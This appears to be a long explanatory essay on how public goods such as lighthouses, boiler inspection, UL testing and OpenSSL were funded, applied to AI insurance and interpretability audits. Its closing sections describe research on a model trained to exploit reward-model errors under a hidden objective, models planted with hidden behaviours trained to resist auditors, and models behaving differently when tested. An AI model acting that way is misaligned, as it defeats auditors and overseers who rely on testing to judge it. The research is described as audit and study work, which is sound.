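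The experiment was also short. Avery and Hamblin had worded their patent application so vaguely that nobody could have guessed it was about lightships. When Trinity House found out, it complained that the pair had no right to collect money, and the Crown cancelled the patent in 1732. The lightship was still there that December, when it broke loose from its moorings. Avery later negotiated to run it on behalf of Trinity House, which owned all 13 lightships in England and Wales by 1832. Avery and Hamblin had planned several more private lightships. Trinity House played a part in the lack of them, so their absence doesn't show that nobody wanted them.

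### Selling the light with something else

Another way to charge for a light is to sell it with a service that people cannot use without paying. *Why consider the lighthouse a public good?* (Candela and Geloso, 2019) argues that lighthouses could have been sold with pilotage, docking and other services for ships. A pilot is a local sailor who comes aboard to steer a ship through waters its crew does not know. Geloso explains in an article for AIER, an American economic research institute, that early pilots were often fishermen and farmers who lit fires on the shore, which advertised their services and made their work easier. Because a pilot would not board without being paid, the fee could cover the cost of the fire. Geloso says that governments later gave guilds a monopoly on pilotage, which made it harder to sell lights and pilotage together.

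The argument is convincing for ships that wanted a pilot, but a ship passing on its way to another port would not have hired one. Evidence from harbours suggests that this limit was important. *Organizations and efficiency in public services* (Bogart, Dunn and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of provider in England and Wales in the early 1830s. Harbour authorities, mostly public bodies that represented local shipping interests, paid for lights from the fees they charged ships to use their port.

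| | Trinity House | Private owners | Harbour authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations with lights | 38 | 13 | 38 |
| Average distance from the nearest port | 14.1 km | 9.3 km | 3.1 km |
| Average distance at which ships could see the light | 14.6 miles | 17.5 miles | 10.4 miles |
| Share that operated only part of the time | 3% | 0% | 46% |
| Average charge per ton | 0.39 pence | 0.67 pence | Included in harbour fees |

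Harbour authorities maintained their lights more cheaply than the other providers, even after Bogart and colleagues allowed for differences in location and technology. One likely reason is that the same workers could repair the lights and the docks. But these lights were weaker and closer to port, and nearly half operated only part of the time. A seller that combines a public good with something else tends to provide the part of the public good that most helps its customers.

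Technology can also change what a seller can charge for. *An update concerning the economics of lighthouses* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes the historian Theresa Levitt, who argues that Coase and Mill were each right about their own period. Before the 1780s most private lights burned coal or candles, and ships could see them from no more than about five miles away. These lights mainly marked harbours, whose visitors were easy to charge. Mirrors and then the Fresnel lens, invented in France in the 1820s, made lights bright enough to guide ships along empty stretches of coast, and no private owner in England bought a Fresnel lens.

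The contrast is probably too sharp. English agents charged for every light a ship had passed, including the Eddystone, 14 miles out at sea. The ships that avoided paying were mainly foreign ones that never stopped at a British port. In 1831, private lights were also visible from at least as far away as Trinity House's, so their owners had adopted some improvements. But Levitt's account explains why a service that companies once sold may need public money after it improves.

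### What private lighthouses cost

A company can sell a service without being its best provider. Private lighthouse owners charged about 70 percent more per ton than Trinity House. After Bogart and colleagues allowed for where and when each lighthouse was built, Trinity House's charges were still 33 to 39 percent lower. Private owners kept 77 percent of their revenue after paying for maintenance and collection, compared with 45 percent for Trinity House.

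Private owners also paid more to collect their dues. Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, explain why with a simple formula. If m owners each pay an agent c pounds to collect dues at each of n ports, the total cost is m × n × c. A single organisation that owns all the lighthouses needs only one agent at each port, so it pays n × c, which is a tenth of what ten owners would pay. The actual gap in agents' rates was smaller. In the same port, private owners paid their agents about three percentage points more of the money collected.

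Parliament expected the 1836 takeover to reduce lighthouse charges, but they hardly changed between 1834 and 1844, partly because Trinity House had borrowed to buy out the private owners and used the charges to repay the debt. Charges had fallen much more between 1820 and 1834, when Trinity House and some of the private owners were under pressure from Parliament but kept their lighthouses. The threat of government action seems to have reduced charges more than the takeover did.

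### The insurer that inspected boilers

Steam boilers powered much of American industry in the nineteenth century, and some exploded. Unlike a lighthouse, which mostly protects other people's property, a boiler inspection protects the owner's own factory, so the owner has a good reason to pay for it.

In April 1865 the boilers of the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamboat, exploded and more than 1,000 people died. Federal law had required steamboat inspections for decades, but government inspectors did not prevent the disaster. The following year businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected its customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one exploded. In England, steam users in Manchester had already formed an association to inspect boilers in the 1850s.

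An example with invented figures shows why boiler owners bought inspection and insurance together. Suppose a boiler has a 1 percent chance of exploding in a year, and an explosion would cost its owner $50,000. An insurer that never inspects the boiler must charge at least $500. If a $50 inspection reduces the chance to 0.2 percent, the expected loss falls to $100, and the insurer can offer both for $150 plus its other costs.

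Combining inspection with insurance also gives a factory owner more reason to trust the inspection. The owner cannot easily tell a careful inspector from a careless one, and an inspector who earns $50 either way could do a poor job. An insurer that will lose $50,000 if it misses a crack has a strong reason to look carefully.

Workers and neighbours were safer too, without paying anything, but only because the owner also had a lot to lose. If an explosion would cost the owner just $5,000 and other people would bear the rest of the harm, a $50 inspection would save the owner only $40 a year. The owner would refuse it, however many lives it might save. American courts at the time made it hard for injured workers to sue their employers, so an inspection was often worth buying only if the factory itself was valuable enough.

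The law's role grew over time. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Investigators blamed a kind of hidden seam crack that ordinary inspections could not find. Massachusetts introduced rules for building boilers two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers soon published a code that many states adopted as law. States also began to require regular inspections, and many let insurers carry them out. Explosions eventually became much rarer, but boilers were better designed and made of better steel by then, so the decline cannot be credited to inspectors alone.

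### The mark on the lamp

Fire insurers faced a harder problem with electrical goods. When an unsafe lamp burned down a house, the insurer usually paid for the damage, not the manufacturer. But an insurer that tested lamps at its own expense would also be helping its competitors.

Insurers solved this by sharing the cost. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. The next year, with money from insurers' associations, he opened a small testing laboratory there that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Manufacturers later paid for the tests themselves, because insurers, shops and local building inspectors wanted to see the UL mark. That created a possible conflict of interest, since the laboratory now depended on fees from the companies it was judging.

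The UL mark lets UL charge for public information. UL cannot charge the people who read the mark, but manufacturers must pay for testing to use it. Local electrical codes that require approved equipment make the mark more valuable, much as royal patents made lighthouses more valuable. But UL had found customers before most of those rules existed, because insurers already wanted fewer fires.

### The software that everyone used

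OpenSSL is software that encrypts information travelling between computers, such as a password sent to a website. By 2014 the two most popular web server programs, which together ran about two thirds of active websites, relied on it for encryption. Anyone could copy it without paying.

In April of that year, researchers announced a flaw called Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message, which the other would send back. The sender stated how long the message was, but the software didn't check that this was true. Someone could send a single word, say that it was about 64,000 characters long, and receive the word followed by whatever was next to it in the other computer's memory. That could include passwords or the secret keys that protected the whole site. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

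Steve Marquess, who handled OpenSSL's finances, wrote soon afterwards that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Only one person worked on it full time, and Marquess thought it needed at least six. Consulting brought in much more money, but clients paid for features they wanted, not for someone to search old code for mistakes. As with the harbour lights, the project could sell one part of the service, but most people needed another.

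Free riding explains why small websites did not pay, but any of the largest technology companies could have hired six programmers and gained more than it spent. These companies had probably not noticed how few people were doing the work, and they acted within weeks once they had. Thirteen companies each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, a total of $3.9 million, to a fund for OpenSSL and other neglected software. OpenSSL soon had more full-time developers. Google also started its own version of OpenSSL, which suggests that a large company could justify much of the cost alone.

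The companies' fund rescued OpenSSL after Heartbleed, but many other free software projects were still in the position OpenSSL had been in. OpenSSL has had other serious flaws since, but nothing on the scale of Heartbleed. In December 2021 a dangerous flaw appeared in Log4j, a widely used program that volunteers maintained. In 2024 an engineer investigating logins that took half a second too long discovered that somebody had hidden a backdoor for attackers in XZ Utils, a compression tool, after spending more than two years gaining the trust of its overworked maintainer.

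Funding has since grown. Germany began paying for work on important free software in 2022, and in March 2026 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others gave $12.5 million to improve its security. AI has also made flaws much easier to find. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 flaws, all of which the start-up AISLE had found with AI. But people still have to check each report and write the fix. That same month the maintainer of curl, another widely used free program, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws after receiving too many worthless AI-written reports. Increasingly, the shortage is of people with the time and skill to fix the software, and most of them still cannot charge its users.

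### Which lessons apply to AI?

Lighthouse fees were collected from ships in port, and this may be the most useful lesson from lighthouses. A safety service that cannot charge everyone it protects may still be able to collect money from developers through the companies they depend on. Most developers need cloud computing companies, large business customers or insurers, any of which could refuse to deal with a developer that has not paid for an audit. This would miss developers that don't need these companies, such as a foreign developer with its own computers and customers, just as lighthouse fees missed ships that never stopped at the port.

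Boiler insurance is a good model for accidents that cost a developer or its customers a lot of money. For example, if an AI agent could delete a company's records, an insurer could sell testing of the agent together with coverage for the loss. Boiler insurance is a much weaker model when most of the harm would fall on other people, or when the loss would bankrupt the insurer too. Boiler insurers could also learn from thousands of similar machines and regular accidents, while an insurer of the most advanced AI models would have neither.

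A safety mark for AI would have an additional problem, because an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. UL can assume that a lamp won't, and that the next lamp from the same factory will behave like the one it tested. A mark could still create demand for AI testing, but if the tests were poor, it would just as easily give buyers false reassurance.

OpenSSL's history offers some hope for free testing tools and other shared software that AI companies use themselves. A few large companies can afford to maintain these tools, and may do so once somebody shows them how little support the tools have. But large companies noticed OpenSSL's lack of support only after Heartbleed, and they could still repair their systems then. Supporters of a service meant to prevent a catastrophe would have to find its customers before the catastrophe, perhaps by publicising smaller accidents or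 persuading a government to require the service.

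## Why is AI insurance on sale while cover for a catastrophe is scarce?

Boiler insurance worked because explosions were fairly common, struck one factory at a time and cost no more than an insurer could pay. Many AI losses are similar, and insurers already sell cover for them. Since 2018 Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered a policy that pays when an AI system's errors exceed a level agreed with the customer. Armilla, which sells policies for insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million of cover for AI mistakes and breaches of regulation. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, offers companies up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by their AI agents. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added AI cover to seven kinds of policy, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026),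 a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

These policies provide affirmative cover, meaning they name AI losses among those the insurer will pay for. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 ways AI could cause a loss and 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people separately judged whether the insurer covers the loss, excludes it or leaves the question open. They found a public position on 461 pairs, of which 243 were affirmative cover, 127 were open and 91 were exclusions.

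Leung and colleagues worked from product pages, regulatory filings and press reports, not signed contracts. If an insurer promised on its website to cover "hallucination", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, they counted it as affirmative cover, regardless of the small print. They therefore treat their count as an upper limit.

They also describe a companion study that compared the products with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the incident records contain no case of it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent harm. Drift may be more common than the records suggest, since a company that loses money on an inaccurate model seldom makes the news. But drift is also easy to insure, because an insurer can measure a model's accuracy before and after a sale. Insurers'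 choice of what to cover seems to depend at least as much on what they can measure as on which harms are most frequent.

### Cover that nobody mentioned

A company without an AI insurance policy may still be covered for AI losses. If an employee relies on a chatbot and gives a client bad advice, the firm's ordinary professional liability policy may pay because the insurer didn't think to exclude chatbots. Insurers call this silent cover. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate by AIUC and its co-authors that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in policies of this kind. AIUC has an interest in a high figure because it sells insurance that covers AI explicitly.

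Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND spent much of 2026 reading insurers' regulatory filings. Their report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, is summarised in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026). They sorted insurers into those that exclude AI, cover it or have not declared a position. The undeclared group is the largest, though they inferred its size by elimination. These insurers' customers may well have cover, but they may have to go to court to get it.

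AI exclusions are spreading. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard clauses that exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI. Verisk, which drafts the clauses, supplies standard wording for more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but RAND found no data on how many insurers have adopted these clauses. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, and that the regulators approved over 80 percent of requests. Insurers that have permission may not use it, and the large insurer AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

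Some exclusions are worded broadly. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a clause that rules out any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could lose its cover because the lawyer suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Exclusions can also be hard to apply. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that it may be difficult to prove whether AI was involved in an incident.

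A count of sellers is therefore misleading. Suppose 1,000 companies have silent cover for AI losses, and their insurers then exclude AI while two start-ups begin selling AI policies to 50 of them. The number of companies selling AI insurance has risen from zero to two, but 950 companies have lost their cover for AI losses.

### What is missing

Two kinds of cover remain scarce. One would pay when a widely used model fails thousands of companies at once. Suppose an update causes a popular model to misread drug doses, and many hospitals discover the problem in the same week. An insurer that covered many of them would face all their claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an error at an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Leung and colleagues found no product that covers this build-up of losses across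 many policyholders.

The other kind of insurance would cover a catastrophe caused by a developer's own model, such as an attack on power grids. CSIS cites a 2025 press report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. That is at most a fifth of the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

Anthropic itself described the problem in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that its policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" and that no single insurer may have the capacity (the money it is willing to put at risk) for a catastrophic incident, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not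 cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that insurance did not pay for all of the copyright settlement and that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises to compensate others.

Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly because investors can sue if a company hides a risk, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about the insurance market, since Anthropic buys insurance and would presumably prefer to tell investors that it had enough. It does not show how much more Anthropic would buy if insurers offered it.

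### What makes a risk insurable?

Insurers have long judged whether they can cover a risk by using a checklist that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. Leung and colleagues reduce it to six conditions. The last concerns deliberate harm and moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else will pay for the damage. The table gives Leung and colleagues' ratings for two risks.

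| Condition | A chatbot gives a wrong answer | A widely used model fails everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens by chance | Yes | Yes |
| Insurers can estimate its likelihood and cost | Yes | Partly |
| Customers' losses are independent | Yes | No |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | Yes | No |
| Customers would pay a premium that insurers could accept | Yes | No |
| The customer does not cause the loss on purpose or through reduced care | Yes | Yes |

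The price of insurance depends partly on whether claims are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $100,000 claim over a wrong chatbot answer. On average it would receive 100 claims a year, costing $10 million. If the claims are independent, the yearly number has a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. The insurer would receive more than 140 claims in fewer than one year in a thousand, so $14 million would be enough for almost any year.

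Now suppose that all 10,000 companies use the same model, and that each year there is a 1 percent chance that it fails all of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It needs $1 billion ready. If investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk, the total premium P, in millions of dollars, has to satisfy:

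P = 10 + 0.08 × (1,000 − P)

This gives about $83 million, or $8,330 per customer. Replacing $1 billion with $14 million in the same formula gives $10.3 million, or $1,030 per customer. Each customer's average loss is $1,000 in both cases, but the shared failure costs eight times as much to insure.

The example exaggerates how much of the $1 billion AI customers must pay for. A reinsurer can use the same money to back hurricane and earthquake policies, because the three risks are unlikely to all cause large losses in the same year. Hurricane losses are correlated too, yet private insurers paid more than $40 billion after Katrina in 2005. Correlation alone therefore should not make an AI loss of a few billion dollars uninsurable.

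Hurricanes differ from model failures mainly in that insurers know more about them. Insurers have more than a century of storm records and can count the houses on a stretch of coast. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover against an AI catastrophe, and informed people put the chance of one anywhere from 0.1 percent to 5 percent a year. The average annual loss is then between $10 million and $500 million. A cautious insurer will charge for the higher figure, while a developer who believes the lower one will refuse to pay that much. They may fail to agree even if both are honest and want a deal.

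Hidden information can also stop trade, as it did for the applicants in Hendren's study, and developers make the problem worse when they restrict access to their models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June that insurers who cannot examine the most advanced models are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Moral hazard is also a bigger problem than the table suggests when the customer is the developer, because a developer, unlike a hospital that uses the model, can make the model safer by being careful.

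The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied a nine-point version of the checklist to generative AI as a whole. It found that AI failed three points, was under strain on five and passed one. A wrong chatbot answer passes the checklist when judged alone, but the association judged every AI risk together. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, argue for assessing the risks one category at a time. Insurers already seem to be doing this, which is why some AI cover is on sale and some is not.

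### The gap that cyber insurance filled

Abraham and Sharkey expect worries that AI can't be insured to prove exaggerated. They point out that policies that neither mention nor exclude AI already cover some AI liability. They predict that explicit AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did, from a few small products to a business worth $16.6 billion in the United States.

The early history of cyber insurance is similar. In the late 1990s, insurers with little data sold the first cyber policies, which had low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers removed digital losses from their general policies while specialists sold separate cover for them. Laws that required companies to tell customers about stolen data gave companies a reason to buy, and a series of large breaches gave insurers data on losses. Hardly anyone sold cyber insurance in 2000 because it lacked data and customers, so its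 scarcity did not show that it was a bad idea.

Cyber insurers could afford even the losses from a failure of shared software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers around the world. Estimates of the cost to insurers reached $1.5 billion.

But the cyber market has grown partly by excluding catastrophic losses. In 2017 a Russian cyberattack called NotPetya spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine, and the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. They refused to pay, calling the attack an act of war. Merck won on appeal and settled with the insurers in January 2024. Lloyd's now requires its members' cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The cyber precedent therefore supports Abraham and Sharkey on chatbot errors and stolen data, but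 it is a much weaker reason to expect cover for the largest losses.

CSIS, by contrast, argues that 20 years is far too long to wait, and that the retreat from AI is structural because insurers cannot see how their customers use it. It wants the government to collect reports of AI incidents, as it does for near misses in aviation, and to prepare a public guarantee for the largest losses. It also recommends licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems, an idea developed by the non-profit organisation that sponsored its study. CSIS concedes that insurers have begun offering affirmative cover without government help. Its case for the incident database is more convincing than its suggestion that missing insurance could halt the AI boom. The database would be cheap, and no single insurer would have much reason to build one for its rivals. The suggestion about the boom is weaker because companies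 have kept adopting AI while regulators approved the exclusions.

### Reactors, bombs and a virus

In the 1950s American insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per nuclear plant, the most they had ever put behind a single risk. But a government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage. Reactor makers refused to go ahead without protection, so that year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and limited total liability to $560 million.

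The industry later replaced most of the government's share. Each plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. The two layers together provide about $16 billion. Nuclear insurance was useful but lacked a top layer, which insurers could not price because no large reactor had ever had a serious accident.

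The largest losses still have no cover. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at roughly ten times the $16 billion limit on American operators' liability. Above that limit, operators owe nothing, and Congress would have to decide who pays. The act made nuclear power insurable partly by leaving the worst losses with the public.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance on the nuclear model. CSIS objects that there are only about a hundred reactors, all at known sites and under one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. That is a good reason not to apply the nuclear model to companies that use AI, but a weak one for exempting developers, since there are even fewer leading developers than reactor owners. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report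 whose 37 authors include staff of AIUC, insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a similar arrangement, with about $500 million of private cover and, above that, an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If five developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would have to pay $4 billion after a disaster, which the largest could probably afford.

Until September 2001, most American commercial policies included terrorism cover at no extra charge, much as older policies now include AI. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers stopped offering cover. In 2002 Congress passed a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism insurance and commits the government to paying most of the losses above a threshold. According to the broker Marsh, about a quarter of large businesses bought the cover in 2003, and well over half did by 2005. Cover had disappeared because insurers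 had learned how much they could lose but had no idea how often attacks might happen. The later purchases show that lack of demand was not the main reason.

The law also required insurers to price attacks that had never happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the government run the same exercise for severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate what a given disaster would cost, such as a popular model failing for a week. Its probability is much harder to estimate, and pricing exercises for terrorism have not solved that problem. The American government also charges nothing in advance for its share of the terrorism risk, which amounts to a subsidy. British insurers, by contrast, have paid since 1993 into Pool Re, a common fund for terrorism losses. The fund pays the government for a guarantee that it has never had to use.

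The most instructive case may be the epidemic insurance that Munich Re, Marsh and Metabiota, a start-up that modelled epidemics, launched in 2018. It was for businesses such as hotels and airlines that would lose customers in an outbreak. The companies had a model, a price and a reinsurer, but hardly anyone, and perhaps nobody, bought the policy before COVID-19 arrived. By contrast, the Wimbledon tennis championships had reportedly paid about $2 million a year for 17 years for cover that included infectious disease, and received about $140 million after cancelling the 2020 tournament.

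The problem here was demand, but the lack of customers did not show that the insurance was worthless. Some businesses may have underestimated the risk. Others may have expected the government to rescue them, and they would have been right, since Congress soon provided about $800 billion in loans to small businesses and forgave most of them. Both explanations are consistent with the sales figures.

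Insurers could not have protected everyone either. The American insurers' trade association estimated in 2020 that small businesses alone were losing at least $255 billion a month. The country's property and casualty insurers had about $800 billion in spare capital, enough to cover those losses for just over three months. The association was fighting proposals to make its members pay, so it had a reason to choose a high figure, but a much lower one would lead to the same conclusion. Insurers could offer pandemic cover in 2018 only because they did not expect to sell much of it.

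These four histories are a biased sample. People remember nuclear and terrorism insurance because the gaps were important enough for governments to fill, and an insurance idea that deserved to fail would probably have been forgotten. The histories still show that insurance worth having can be scarce for decades, and for different reasons.

### Who would buy catastrophe cover?

A Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries suggests that demand for AI insurance in general is large. More than 90 percent said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent more for it. But the respondents did not have to buy anything. *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (Snape, 2026) reports the view of Neil Kessler, who runs the insurance broker CRC Specialty. He finds that businesses recognise the risk, but he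 expects harder conversations about how much they could lose and what they can spend. Kessler's customers are closer to a real purchase than the survey respondents were, and the pandemic policy is another reason to take his experience seriously.

A developer has even less reason to insure against a catastrophe. It could not pay for the largest losses itself, so cover for them would mainly benefit other people. Its owners may also expect the government to rescue it. Suppose a disaster would cost a developer $20 billion, and its owners think there is an even chance that the government would pay. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent each year, full cover is worth about $100 million a year to them, apart from the value of avoiding a large loss. An insurer that would have to pay whether or not the government helped needs at least $200 million a year, so no sale takes place even if both sides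 agree on the risk.

Liability law can affect the supply of cover as well as the demand. Strict liability should encourage developers to buy insurance. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that it could also make insurance against injury far more expensive, which would hurt the people strict liability is supposed to protect.

### Would insurance make developers safer?

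The scarcity of catastrophe cover is therefore weak evidence against it, because we would expect hardly any to be on sale whether or not it would do much good. But people who propose it as a safety measure also want it to make developers more careful.

Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in a 2025 study that cyber insurers mostly failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on lower prices and broader cover, asked shallow questions and seldom held customers to their answers. By paying customers' ransoms, they may even have helped to finance the criminals. CSIS replies that cyber insurers could not check a customer's defences and never pooled their data, and that AI insurers could do both. That is possible, but cyber insurers had two decades and billions of dollars in premiums to do the same, and rivals would have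 undercut any insurer that tried.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a way to avoid that competition. Insurance can make people less careful, so Trout argues that it improves safety only if the insurer's influence outweighs this moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Customers will abandon a chatbot that gives them bad answers, so its developer already has a reason to improve it, but they have much less reason to punish a developer for a small risk to everyone else.

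Trout therefore favours a law that would make developers insure only against catastrophes, rather than every kind of accident. The law would encourage the leading developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. It would also forbid developers to rely on a captive, an insurer owned by a single developer, because a captive would put only that developer's own money at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives.

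Suppose five developers form a mutual that covers each of them for $20 billion, and each has a 1 percent chance of a claim in any year. Claims would average $1 billion a year, or $200 million per member. One member could halve its own risk by spending $50 million a year on safety, which would save the mutual $100 million a year. If all five pay the same premium, that member would get back only $20 million of the saving, so it would not spend the money. The other four would gain $80 million, so they have good reason to make the spending a condition of membership or to charge less to members who do it. An ordinary insurer would also like to save $100 million, but a customer who disliked its conditions could move to a rival.

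American nuclear operators have something like this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and the mutual insurer that covers those plants requires its members to belong to the institute. Operators knew that a second accident anywhere could close all of them down. It is less clear whether AI developers feel the same way about a rival's accident, because they might gain the rival's customers.

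A single mutual insurer would end competition on leniency, but its members would own it, and they might all prefer weak conditions and low premiums, particularly if the public pays for harm above $20 billion. The mutual would also need to know which precautions reduce the risk, and it would have few claims to learn from. In the example, the chance of no claim is 95 percent in any given year and 60 percent over ten years. Premiums and any discounts for safety would therefore depend on its experts' judgement for a long time.

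Trout thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form unless a law requires it, so its absence is what Trout would expect. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from a general push towards AI insurance. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that the research was complete before the job began and that AIUC did not fund it. It is also not obvious that a single mutual owned by the developers would help AIUC, a start-up that wants to insure them.

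Financial markets might take on part of the risk. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and an insurer or pool then uses it to pay claims. For a hurricane, the contract can specify wind speed at a certain place. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. A provider's outage is easy to verify but is a poor measure of loss, because a day offline might cost customers little, and a model could give subtly wrong answers for a year without going offline. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* nevertheless lists such bonds, along with a developers' mutual and a government guarantee, as possible ways to cover disasters like a loss of control over an AI system. Its authors think ordinary AI policies could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but they treat these disasters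 as a separate problem that needs its own instruments.

None of these instruments works for human extinction. The financial columnist Levine (2025) observed in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that nobody would be left to sue, so nobody would pay. An insurer could promise any sum against extinction at no risk to itself, and would have no financial reason to check whether the developer was careful. At best, a mutual could reduce the risk indirectly, by requiring precautions against a $20 billion accident that also happen to prevent a worse one.

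## Is the scarcity of interpretability audits a verdict on interpretability?

Insurers who cannot examine a model have to guess how dangerous it is. An interpretability audit could help them, as well as hospitals, governments and anyone else who relies on a model they did not build.

A language model processes text using billions of numbers called weights. This produces further numbers called activations, which are the outputs of small computing units called neurons. An auditor who reads the model's answers learns how it behaved in the situations tested, and might learn why by also studying the activations. The auditor might then report to the customer that the model behaves better when it is under test, or that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge has left that knowledge in place.

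The auditor needs access to the weights or activations, a method that turns millions of activations into something a person can read, and a standard for what counts as a finding. The standard is important because several interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A careful auditor would try the same method on a random network. The auditor could also alter the part of the model that supposedly causes a behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes.

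Few companies sell interpretability audits. The methods may be too unreliable to support a guarantee, developers may keep outsiders away and do the work themselves, or the people who would benefit may be unable to pay. Only the first explanation would count against interpretability itself. Researchers in the field do not claim to have solved the reliability problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) presents assurance about how AI systems will behave as something to expect from further progress.

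### How well do the methods work?

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an objective that they kept secret from its auditors. Developers often train a model with the help of a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers taught their model to exploit errors in this scoring. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong, because invented documents in its training data said that reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team failed, and it could only exchange messages with the model.

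Access clearly helped, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so the experiment does not show how much interpretability contributed. It also involved only one model and four teams.

*AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test. Researchers planted 14 hidden behaviours in language models, each in two ways and with two levels of training to resist discovery, which made 56 models. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that only send the model prompts and read its answers. Interpretability tools were useful on models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but those models were the easiest to audit anyway.

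Many interpretability tools rely on a sparse autoencoder. Researchers turned to these because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations x at some point in a model as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and each f is that feature's current strength. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce x accurately while keeping nearly all the f's at zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one idea that a person can recognise, such as deception. But training selects only for an accurate sum with few terms, and the wrong features can produce one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders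 on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of those features.

The practical results have also been disappointing. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (2025), by Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes an attempt to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and the team gave autoencoders lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that they sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

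These results count against one tool more than against interpretability as a whole. The method that did better at DeepMind, a linear probe, also uses the model's internal activity, so an auditor could use it too. But a probe finds only what someone has already thought of and collected examples of, and an auditor also has to look for dangers nobody has listed.

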